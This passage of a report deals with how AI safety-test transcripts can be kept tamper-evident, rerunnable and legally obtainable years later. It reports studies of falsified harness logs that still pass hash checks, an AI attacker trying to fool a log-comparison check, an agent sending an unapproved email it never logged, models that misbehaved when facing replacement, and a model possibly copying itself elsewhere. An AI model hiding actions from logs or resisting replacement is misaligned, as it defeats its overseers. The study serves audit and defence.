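Suppose the escrow works, and in 2035 the patient's expert opens the evaluator's 10,000 transcripts from 2027. The developer's lawyers will probably ask how anyone knows that nobody has edited them since. Cheap, well-understood methods can show whether anyone has, as long as the evaluator applied them in 2027. The expert may also want to know how the model would have handled a patient who wasn't in the test, and finding out requires someone who can still run the model.

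### How to show that nobody changed a file

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Changing a single comma in a transcript gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the evaluator had printed a hash of its archive in the 2027 report, the expert could compute the hash again in 2035 and compare the two.

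A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, which can cause false alarms. Many harnesses save transcripts as JSON, which allows the same content to have different spacing and field order. An archivist who opened a transcript in 2030 and saved it again might change its hash without changing a word. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format for records of AI decisions that avoids this by converting each record to a standard form of JSON before hashing it. The format also rejects any record that uses the same field name twice, because some programs would read the first value and others the last. An archive can more simply keep the original file untouched and treat any converted version as an extra copy.

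A hash chain protects a growing log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if somebody alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. But whoever controls the log can alter entry 500 and recompute every later hash. They can also cut off the last hundred entries, and the remaining hashes will still match. Someone who doesn't control the log therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash.

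For a finished set of transcripts, a Merkle tree is more useful, because it lets a custodian prove that one transcript belongs to the set without showing the others. The evaluator hashes every transcript, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. With a set of eight, an expert who receives only transcript 7 can check it like this:

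1. Hash transcript 7.
2. Combine the result with the hash of transcript 8, which the custodian supplies, and hash the pair.
3. Combine that with the supplied hash that covers transcripts 5 and 6, and hash again.
4. Combine that with the supplied hash that covers transcripts 1 to 4, and hash again. The result should equal the root.

The custodian supplies three hashes for a set of eight transcripts, and each doubling of the set adds one more. The proof takes 20 hashes for about a million transcripts (2^20), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for the triage test's 10,000. In the lawsuit, the custodian could hand over only the 200 transcripts about symptoms like the patient's, prove that they came from the original set, and keep the other 9,800 confidential.

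Computing power is no obstacle to hashing and signing records. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built and signed a hash tree over 100,000 short records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro chip, and checked one record's place in it in about 4 microseconds. Full transcripts take longer to hash, but an ordinary computer can hash 2 GB in seconds.

Beshane also warns that a hash doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. If a record contains only "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it.

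#### Outside timestamps

Someone could still rewrite the transcripts in 2034, build a new tree and claim that its root dates from 2027. To rule this out, the evaluator can send the original root, without the transcripts, to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both.

The timestamp proves that the transcripts existed in that exact form by that date, but they could still be inaccurate, or the evaluator could have edited them the day before. The evaluator should therefore get the timestamp as soon as the test ends, before anyone has had time to find embarrassing results and change them.

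Timestamps would also help if the AI Office chose which of a developer's transcripts to inspect. If the developer had to submit a root on the day its test ended, it couldn't rewrite transcripts after learning which ones the AI Office wanted.

### Public logs

A dishonest evaluator could timestamp two versions of its results and show people whichever suited it. A public transparency log makes this harder. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries, but readers can detect if it changes or removes old ones. Such logs already record the certificates that identify websites.

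In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published RFC 9943, a standard for supply-chain records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An issuer signs a statement. An evaluator, for example, could sign a statement that a certain root covers its test of a certain model. The operator of a log checks the signature, checks the statement against the operator's own published rules, adds the statement to the log, and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a Merkle proof that the statement is in the log, and anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the operator.

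An issuer can register just a hash if the statement is too large or too sensitive to send. It can also register the same statement in several logs, which would help an evaluator whose evidence has to outlast a log operator. The standard is for software supply chains, where a statement might list a product's components or give the result of a security scan, but Birkholz and colleagues expect it to work for other kinds of supply chain. They also want to ensure that companies can't "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later".

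Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer can register a false statement in the log, or register only some of its statements. They advise readers to accept only statements that have a receipt from a log they trust. A hospital could apply that rule to test reports, but an evaluator that had run three tests could still register only the most flattering report. If evaluators registered each test plan before starting, readers would at least notice a plan that never led to a result.

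The log also doesn't preserve the transcripts. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signed records of how AI agents write software, and notes that a signature reveals whether a record was edited but doesn't prevent anyone from deleting it. An evaluator would still need storage that nobody can secretly erase, such as the kind US brokers use under Rule 17a-4. Otherwise the patient's lawyer might find a valid receipt for transcripts that no longer exist.

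### A valid chain can have gaps

A hash chain can show that nobody altered the recorded entries, but not that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails with a person's approval and logs both. In the other, the agent also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical and their signatures are equally valid, so nobody can tell from the log alone which history happened. A stronger signature wouldn't help, because the third email was never in the log.

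In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail server lists four. To detect such an omission, an auditor needs a record that the agent didn't write, such as the mail server's. A single genuine transcript is enough to show that a model once gave dangerous advice, but to show that it never did so in a test, the evaluator has to show that no runs are missing.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a real harness falsify its own records in 28 runs, dropping the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness's hash chain over its records still passed verification in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

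They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It also rejects calls with certain invalid arguments and leaves them out of the record. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made. Someone using those records to judge the model's behavior would have no sign that anything was missing.

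Without a second record to compare against, careful reading is a poor way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people to find the alterations.

| Reader | Altered records it spotted | Unaltered records it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
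| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

A second log, which the researchers kept outside the harness, did much better. It recorded the messages between harness and model, the programs that started and the files that changed. The researchers looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two logs. In 84 new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms.

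When another AI model tried to fool the method by copying a genuine sentence to a different place in the record, the original check missed all 35 attempts. After a one-line fix, the attacker failed in all 50 attempts of the next round. The second log is also incomplete. For example, it records whether the last program in a run succeeded, but not the program's text output.

The model's supplier may hold a third copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's records of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every one matched the second log exactly. Zero data retention removes this check. As a compromise, a developer could keep only a hash of each exchange, which could later confirm the evaluator's transcript without storing the test questions. The evaluator would probably have to agree to this, because the EU code restricts what developers may store. Bills could also help, because some runs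 are probably missing if the developer charged for far more text than the transcripts contain.

Harnesses can also lose records in a crash. A program can guard against this by waiting for each record to reach the disk before it continues, but Beshane found that this cut the speed from about 27,000 records a second to about 240. That slowdown is serious for a system that handles thousands of requests a second, but matters much less to an evaluator, who could still write 10,000 short records in about 40 seconds. A language model would take much longer than that to answer 10,000 questions.

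#### OpenAI's missing audit entries

Between November 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI failed to record some entries in its customers' audit logs, which list administrative actions such as creating an access key or adding a user. The logs don't contain test transcripts, but an evaluator might need them to establish who could have accessed its account during a test.

OpenAI says it had split one large service into several smaller ones and misconfigured one of them, which then dropped audit entries instead of publishing them. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the problem from customers on 19 February and deployed a fix a little over two hours after opening an incident.

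The fault affected 18 types of entry. OpenAI could rebuild part of the data from its other databases, but it had no other record of who had made each change or from which internet address. For six types, it could recover only the latest change to each item. It asked Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, for a detailed history of the databases, but Azure didn't have one.

Counting the entries could have revealed the loss, but a hash chain wouldn't have, because the missing entries never reached the log and the rest would have formed a valid chain. OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected drops in log volume, and it is adding the details of who made each change to a second database. It advised affected customers to consider using their own records for the period.

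An evaluator can run a similar check on the last day of a test. If there are 9,940 transcripts from 2,000 tasks with five attempts each, 60 are missing. The evaluator may still have access to the model and be able to repeat those runs.

### How soon models disappear

Even with a complete, unaltered set of transcripts, someone has to run the model again to answer a new question. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report on 22 model retirements by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, with a range of about 4 to 40 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The EU AI Act's ten-year retention period for documents is more than seven times the median.

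The 22 cases don't cover every retirement. After a model is retired, its developer may still have the weights, and another company may still offer the model. For example, Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own service on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud had set a later date for retiring it. Evaluators should therefore record which service they used as well as which model.

If the triage model came out in late 2027 and lasted the median time, its developer would retire it around spring 2029, about a year before the patient came to the emergency department and about six years before the lawsuit.

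#### Why a replacement won't do

A service that retires a model often suggests a newer one. Ku and Siddiqui checked how much difference the change made on 50 cases that each model had to approve or decline. The company hosting the models, Groq, had recommended these replacements:

| Old model | Suggested replacement | Approvals, old and new | Decisions that changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
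| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | 23, then 6 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 26% to 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | 49, then 17 | 32 of 50 (64%) | 50% to 76% |

The 64% figure is weak evidence about replacements in general. Llama 3.1 8B approved 49 of the 50 cases, so it was hardly distinguishing between them, and any stricter model would have reversed a large share of its decisions. The 38% figure is stronger evidence, because Llama 3.3 70B approved some cases and declined others.

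The settings also didn't match in either comparison. The Llama models could write at most 120 tokens and had no reasoning setting, while the GPT-OSS models could write up to 900 tokens and used a low level of reasoning. Some of the changed decisions may therefore be due to the settings. Ku and Siddiqui also made the comparisons from runs that Siddiqui had already done for another purpose.

Ordinary randomness is a less likely explanation, because each model judged each case three times and its decision varied in only 4 of the 200 combinations of model and case. The 38% figure is rough and comes from one small set of cases, but it is enough to show that nobody should assume a replacement behaves like the old model. If the patient's expert ran the triage test on the newer model in 2035, the expert might learn little about the old one.

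A transcript can therefore still be available when the test can no longer be rerun. The expert could still read the old answers, recalculate the score, and have a better grader mark them again, including those the original grader passed. But if no test case described a young woman with the patient's symptoms, the transcripts couldn't show what the model would have advised.

#### Asking more questions at the start

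An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing foreseeable variations while it still has the model. In the triage test, it could change the patient's age or sex in each case and store the model's answers. Ku and Siddiqui recommend deciding on these variations in advance and keeping every raw response. They also recommend recording in the archive which questions nobody tested and which ones nobody will be able to answer once the model is gone.

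The evaluator also needs to know how often the model changes its answer when the question stays the same. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether a different answer is due to the patient's age or to chance. Measuring this takes many repeats. If a model gives the same answer 30 times, the 95% interval for how often it would give a different one still extends up to 11%. According to Ku and Siddiqui, it takes 157 identical answers to bring that limit below 2.4%.

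The same formula gives 43% for five identical answers, and the triage test has only five answers per task. All these figures assume that the repeats are independent. Five attempts at each of 2,000 tasks are plenty for an average score, but they are little evidence of how reliably the model handled any one case. The evaluator could run perhaps 20 of the most dangerous cases 157 times each, which would add 3,140 runs to the 10,000.

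### What a rerun needs

Even if the developer still has the model in 2035, it can't repeat the test with the model alone.

| What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model snapshot | The developer runs a later version with the same name |
| The harness and the exact versions of its software | A different harness drops or shortens some answers |
| Settings and hidden instructions | The model has less room to reason than it had in 2027 |
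| Safety filters around the model | A filter blocks answers that it used to let through |
| The grader model and its instructions | A different grader marks the same answer differently |
| The tools and their responses | A medical website has changed its advice since the test |
| Random seeds | The harness picks different tasks or puts them in a different order |

It is easy to lose track of which snapshot was tested, because a general model name can point to different versions over time. Kainan and Hershman's log has separate fields for the model the user requested and the model that answered, and it also records the harness version. An evaluator should save both model names for every run, since the service might switch versions during a test.

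A random seed is a starting number that lets a program repeat the same sequence of random choices. It can restore the order of the tasks, but it may not make a hosted model give identical answers. In runs that Ku and Siddiqui studied with the models' randomness set to zero, the wording of the stated reasons still varied in 64 of the 200 combinations of model and case. A fair rerun would therefore compare how often the model gives dangerous advice instead of expecting the same text.

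Runs of ordinary software are much easier to repeat. Zhao describes a test of rules for detecting AI agents with more access than they need. It covers 1,187 agent configurations and runs in about a second. With all software fixed at known versions, a new run reproduced the earlier output byte for byte. The test called no language model, so it is a good guide to how reproducible a harness and its scoring code could be, but not to how reproducible a model's answers would be.

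Old scores may be hard to recheck if the grader was a hosted model, because its provider may retire it as quickly as the model under test. An evaluator that uses a grader with public weights can save the grader's files and run it again later. Otherwise, the evaluator should at least store the grader's full answers, including any explanation of each mark, so that a person can check them.

Tools are similar. If the model looked up drug doses on a live website in 2027, the evaluator should store the pages the model received. A rerun could then use the same pages, although the model might ask for different ones.

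### Promises to keep old models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The stated reasons include research on past models, users who value particular models, the possible welfare of the models, and tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement. Checking old safety tests is not among the stated reasons.

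The promise doesn't clearly cover snapshots that evaluators tested but Anthropic never released, such as the early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that AISI tested. Anthropic might keep such snapshots anyway, but an evaluator would be wise to get a written commitment before the test.

Keeping the weights is also different from letting people use them. Anthropic says the cost of offering models grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company kept the model available to paying subscribers, and to software developers on request. Anthropic didn't commit to doing this for every model. A court might need only a few days of access to an old model, which should cost far less than offering it to the public permanently.

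The promise also doesn't cover what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic also commit to having others take over the weights in that case and keep them until they are safe to release. A developer should make these arrangements while it is financially healthy, because it would have less to spend on them if it got into financial trouble.

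Some models may be too dangerous to keep. *On model weight preservation* discusses the argument that a company might need to shut down a harmful model quickly, and that keeping its weights could then be reckless because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. It also gives the response that such weights could be kept offline and isolated, as laboratories do with smallpox. If offline storage can be made secure, it seems better than deletion for a model that caused a serious incident, because investigators are especially likely to want to run that model again.

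All four models in Ku and Siddiqui's comparison have public weights, so anyone who saved the files could still run them after Groq stopped offering them. For other models, the developer could publish a hash of the weights at the time of the test. An independent observer could then check in 2035 that the developer had loaded the same file before repeating the test.

### File formats, keys and storage costs

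Plain text is the safest format for transcripts, because almost any computer can read it. JSON is a good choice if the evaluator also stores a short description of each field. Dai and colleagues worked with five record formats, from a chat log to a database of events, and needed only 15 to 26 lines of code per format to split a record into its parts. Such code is easy to write while the people who built the harness are available, but could take much longer to write in 2035 if nobody remembers what the fields meant.

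If the key to an encrypted archive is lost, the transcripts become unreadable, so the escrow arrangement splits the key among several holders. The evaluator also signs its records with a private key, and others check the signatures with the matching public key. Old signatures remain valid if the evaluator loses the private key, but anyone who steals it can sign forged transcripts and put any date on them.

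The evaluator would then have to revoke the key, which casts doubt on its genuine records too. Under the rules Abak proposes, a record signed with a revoked key no longer counts as authenticated, whatever date the signer wrote on it. An outside timestamp would prove that the evaluator's records existed before the theft.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a signature may also fail its check after an expiry date, even if the record is still good. The methods used to check records get weaker over time as well. MD5, an older kind of hash, is still common in file repositories, but Ku and Siddiqui don't accept it as proof that a file is intact. An archive meant to last 15 years should get a new timestamp, with a stronger method if necessary, before the old timestamp becomes unreliable.

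The public key has to come from outside the archive. Otherwise someone who replaced the transcripts could replace the key too, and every signature would appear valid. Printing the key in the evaluator's report would be enough.

Storage is cheap by comparison. At an assumed price of 2.5 US cents per gigabyte a month, keeping the 2 GB of transcripts in the cloud would cost 60 cents a year. Dai and colleagues calculated that a second log would be 1.08 times the size of the records, which would bring the total to about 4.2 GB. Three copies of everything would cost less than $4 a year, or about $56 over 15 years. Their software used more space because it kept every version of files that some harnesses rewrote at each step, but that would only roughly double the bill. The hashes of all 10,000 transcripts would add 320 kB.

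Different companies should hold the three copies, and someone should recompute the hashes once a year. If a copy of a transcript is damaged, its hash will no longer match, and the custodian can replace it from another copy. The check takes little computing, but someone has to remain responsible for it until 2042.

Model weights need more space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB, which would cost $300 a year at the same price. A large developer could easily afford to store every snapshot that an outside evaluator tests. Running an old model again would cost more because it requires computers and staff, but the developer would have to pay for that only if somebody had a good reason to ask for it.

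## What should be deleted or kept secret, and who may see the rest?

Keeping everything for a future investigator to sort through can harm people, even though storage is cheap. The archive may hold a patient's medical history, instructions for making a weapon, or test questions that stop being useful once a developer has seen them.

### Personal data

Article 5 of the GDPR lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. The article doesn't specify a number of years, so each custodian has to choose a period and be able to justify it. The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research and for archiving in the public interest, with safeguards, but a commercial archive can't assume that it qualifies.

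People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. It may refuse if it needs the data to comply with EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim. If the triage firm's test logs are part of its technical documentation, the AI Act's ten-year duty gives it a solid reason to refuse. The outside evaluator has no such duty, so it would need another reason, and a general fear of being sued would not be enough.

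The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but removing names often doesn't make data anonymous. Hospital staff might easily recognise a 31-year-old with a rare heart condition who came in on Christmas night. The 500 past cases in the triage firm's 2029 test carry this risk. The outside evaluator could avoid it by inventing the patients in its 2,000 tasks, which would leave it with little personal data beyond the names of its staff.

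Cybersecurity tests can collect personal data by accident. In the 2026 incidents, models got into real organisations' systems, so the transcripts may include passwords or customer records. An investigator needs to know that a model copied a customer table, and when, but rarely needs the customers' names. The custodian can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "customer 14". It should keep the original under restricted access until someone has checked that the cleaned copy still supports the findings, and then delete the names from the original.

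### Dangerous, secret and classified material

In its guide for evaluators, Canada's ISED favours openness by default but advises them to withhold dangerous datasets, findings that would help people get around a model's safeguards, and test items that could end up in training data. An evaluator of biological risks may have detailed questions and answers about making weapons. It can publish how it built and checked the dataset, with a few harmless invented examples, and show the real items only to vetted people who need them.

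If a model writes what look like working instructions for a weapon during a test, storing the transcript offline in a government facility is usually better than deleting it. Deletion would prevent theft, but those few transcripts may be the main evidence for the test's most important result, and without them nobody could check whether the instructions would have worked. For the most dangerous passages, two experts could independently grade the answer and describe its flaws without repeating the method, and the custodian could then delete the passage.

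Deleting a transcript needn't prevent verification of the rest of the archive. If the evaluator built a Merkle tree from 10,000 transcripts and published its root, the custodian can delete one transcript and keep its hash, and the other 9,999 will still match the root.

Test questions also need to be kept secret so that developers don't train models on them. ISED warns that a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so an evaluator has to withhold a large share of them to make much difference. Even sending a question to a hosted model may reveal it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully private one. The secrecy can end when the evaluator stops using the test.

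Evaluation records can reveal developers' trade secrets. A model chooses each word from a list of probabilities, and some evaluators record these probabilities because they make scores more precise. But outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's design, so an archive that includes them is more sensitive than one with only the text.

Claims of secrecy can also protect a developer from criticism. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer might want to hide which version it submitted so that it can release a different one. Because the version numbers proposed for the escrow index are arbitrary, a developer would have little excuse for hiding which version it submitted.

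| Material | What to do with it | When secrecy could end |
|---|---|---|
| Names and other identifying details | Replace with labels, then delete | Doesn't apply |
| Working passwords and access keys | Cancel them, then delete | Doesn't apply |
| Instructions for weapons or serious attacks | Store offline; delete only the worst passages, after marking | Probably never |
| Unpublished test items | Keep | When the evaluator retires the test |
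| Training methods and hidden reasoning | Keep, sealed | On a review date agreed in advance |
| Classified material | Leave with the government body responsible | When that body declassifies it |

The public index might show only that a classified part exists and which agency holds it. Even a court may not get access to that part, because the US government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep material out of a civil case.

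### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI promises users that it will normally remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. In 2025 a court in New York ordered it to stop removing them. The case concerned users' chats, but a custodian of safety-test transcripts could face the same conflict between a promise to delete records and a court order to keep them.

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its logs as evidence of what ChatGPT had copied. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would do this without an order. She then ordered it to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", including those that users or privacy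 laws required it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI explained that the order covered its consumer plans, its Team plan and most software developers who used its models. The order didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention, so it would not have preserved tests that an evaluator ran under that setting.

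At a hearing in late May, Wang said that the order was "not forever" and that the chats wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). A month later, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift the order. He reasoned that some users may delete chats because they used them to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, the surviving chats would be a biased sample, as would an evaluator's records if it deleted only its embarrassing or failed runs.

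The two sides ended the dispute by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save newly deleted data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the news organisations had listed. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the saved data.

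The agreement let European users' deletions go ahead without settling whether an American order can override European privacy law. An international evaluator could still face an American order to keep data that European law requires it to delete. If it already stored personal details separately from the test results, it could offer a judge a compromise between keeping everything and deleting everything.

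### METR's near miss

Anyone who keeps evidence also has to protect it. In early May 2026 someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to leading models. The attackers used AI agents for much of the operation, which included scanning METR's public services, trying stolen passwords and sending staff deceptive messages.

During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public website for reading transcripts. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug made unpublished data reachable too. METR had also mistakenly put some sensitive transcripts, from private models or with hidden reasoning, in that database.

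METR had shut down nearly all its public services after the warning, but a few days later it restored the faulty one without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR, which took the service offline and paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug and believes they read no private data.

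The exposure required two mistakes, one in the software and one in sorting the files. METR has since moved its public website onto systems separate from its internal ones. An archive that nobody needs to consult every day would be safer still with no connection to a public website.

Two months earlier, a fault silently switched off the login page of an app on a researcher's personal cloud server, and an attacker stole a key for using public models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The extra use didn't stand out because METR runs such large tests. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, which limited the damage.

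METR specialises in this work and had passed an outside review of its security controls. A hospital or a small software firm would probably be worse at protecting the evidence. This is a strong argument against giving a complete copy to everyone with an interest in it.

### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Office has the broadest powers over developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for these developers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

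In the AI Act's current text on the European Commission's website, Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, which could include stored transcripts. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's answers aren't enough or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. Both articles are about developers, so neither gives the AI Office a clear way to demand files from an outside evaluator.

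Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and the same access as the developer's own staff. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the test. The Commission and its experts would then have the only transcripts.

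Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for the original purpose, and the 2026 regulation applies the same rule to the experts. The Commission can generally impose a fine until five years after a breach ends. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission may therefore keep its files for a long time in a contested case, but a patient who looks for them there in 2035 may not find them.

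National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, including the triage assistant. The 2024 wording of Article 74, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives these authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. They can see source code only if they give reasons and meet further conditions. Under the 2024 wording of *Article 75*, an authority that couldn't get information about the underlying model could ask the AI Office, which had 30 days to supply whatever was relevant. A national authority could therefore learn what the developer knew about the triage model only from records that still existed.

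### What American courts can demand

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Courts differ on whether control means a legal right to obtain a document or the ability to get it in practice.

Suppose the triage patient sued in the US. The evaluator controls its transcripts on the tool vendor's platform, but the developer might control them too if its contract let it demand the raw data. The patient could also subpoena the evaluator, the vendor or an escrow agent directly, even if they aren't parties to the case. A patient suing in Europe could use section 1782 of the federal judicial code to ask a US judge to order people in the judge's district to produce evidence for the case, though the judge can refuse.

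The request also has to be proportionate. In the copyright case, OpenAI had tens of billions of chat logs. The news organisations first asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million with names and other private details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

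Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) explains that the judges relied on three safeguards for users: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order limiting what the plaintiffs could do with the logs. The judges also accepted that apparently irrelevant chats could matter to OpenAI's defence. The same reasoning applies to a safety test. If a developer searched 10,000 transcripts for "heart attack" and handed over only the matches, the patient's expert would not see the cases in which the model mistook a heart attack for indigestion.

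In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it began to filter out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed a decision on penalties. The news organisations asked for penalties again in July, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it could search them.

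If a party loses electronic evidence that it should have kept for a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) of the federal rules lets the judge repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A firm that routinely deleted records when it had no reason to expect a lawsuit would normally face no penalty.

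### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, will strengthen the position of European claimants. It lets people claim compensation for injury from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so it would cover the triage assistant.

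The patient would normally use it against the triage firm, as the product's manufacturer. The developer could also be liable if its model was the defective component. The hospital doesn't count as a manufacturer unless it substantially modified the assistant, so a claim against it would usually rest on national negligence law.

The directive's disclosure rule works in steps:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
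2. The court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. The court protects trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them.
4. If the evidence is hard to follow, the court can require the defendant to present it in an accessible and understandable form.

If the defendant doesn't disclose what it should, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. The patient still has to prove the injury and that the defect caused it, but the court presumes causation too if the injury is typical of that kind of defect. Unlike the harshest American penalties, the presumption of defectiveness doesn't depend on the defendant's motive. A triage firm that refused to hand over its 2029 test to protect its hidden instructions could lose the argument about whether its product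 was safe.

Because of the words "at its disposal", a firm that had deleted its transcripts years earlier under an ordinary policy could say that it had nothing to disclose. The patient might then rely on a separate rule for cases that are excessively difficult to prove because of their technical complexity. Under this rule, if the patient shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court can presume them. National courts will have to decide how leniently to treat a firm that made the case difficult to prove by deleting the evidence.

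The disclosure rule also doesn't cover the outside evaluator's transcripts, because it applies to the defendant and the evaluator isn't one. To get them, the patient would have to use whatever national law allows against third parties.

| Time limit | When it starts | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years to sue | When the patient knew, or reasonably should have known, of the injury, the defect and who was liable | For a claim in 2035, no earlier than 2032 |
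| 10 years, after which the right to compensation ends | When the product reached the market or entered service | January 2038 |
| 25 years, for injuries that are slow to appear | The same date | January 2053 |

The switch to a new model in 2029 might count as a substantial modification, which would restart the ten-year period for the modified product. Otherwise, the right to sue over an ordinary injury ends in January 2038, the same month in which the triage firm may discard its technical documentation. For an injury that takes longer to appear, the right to sue could outlast the documentation by 15 years.

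### What people can get without a court

A hospital is entitled to the triage assistant's instructions for use. Article 13 of the AI Act requires these to include the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and the known circumstances in which it might cause harm. This gives the hospital a summary but no transcripts. Any further access, including any right to audit the supplier, depends on the hospital's contract. The triage firm can also complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks its duties.

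The patient can ask the hospital for a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The first copy is free, and the hospital normally has a month to reply. The copy should include the patient's exchange with the assistant if the log still exists, so the patient should ask within months. A letter that mentions a possible claim would also give the hospital a reason to stop its routine deletion.

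The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, a guide to that part of the AI Act, lists two other rights. Article 85 lets people complain to a national authority, which can use its powers to see the documents. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems. An explanation of one decision would not show how often the assistant made the same mistake in tests.

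Researchers have fewer rights to see the evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for safety tests. The scientific panel that advises the AI Office can ask the Commission to obtain information for it, but researchers outside the panel have no such right. They can use published transcripts, ask an evaluator for access under a confidentiality agreement, or file freedom-of-information requests with public bodies such as CAISI and AISI. Those bodies can withhold trade secrets and security information.

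### Graded access

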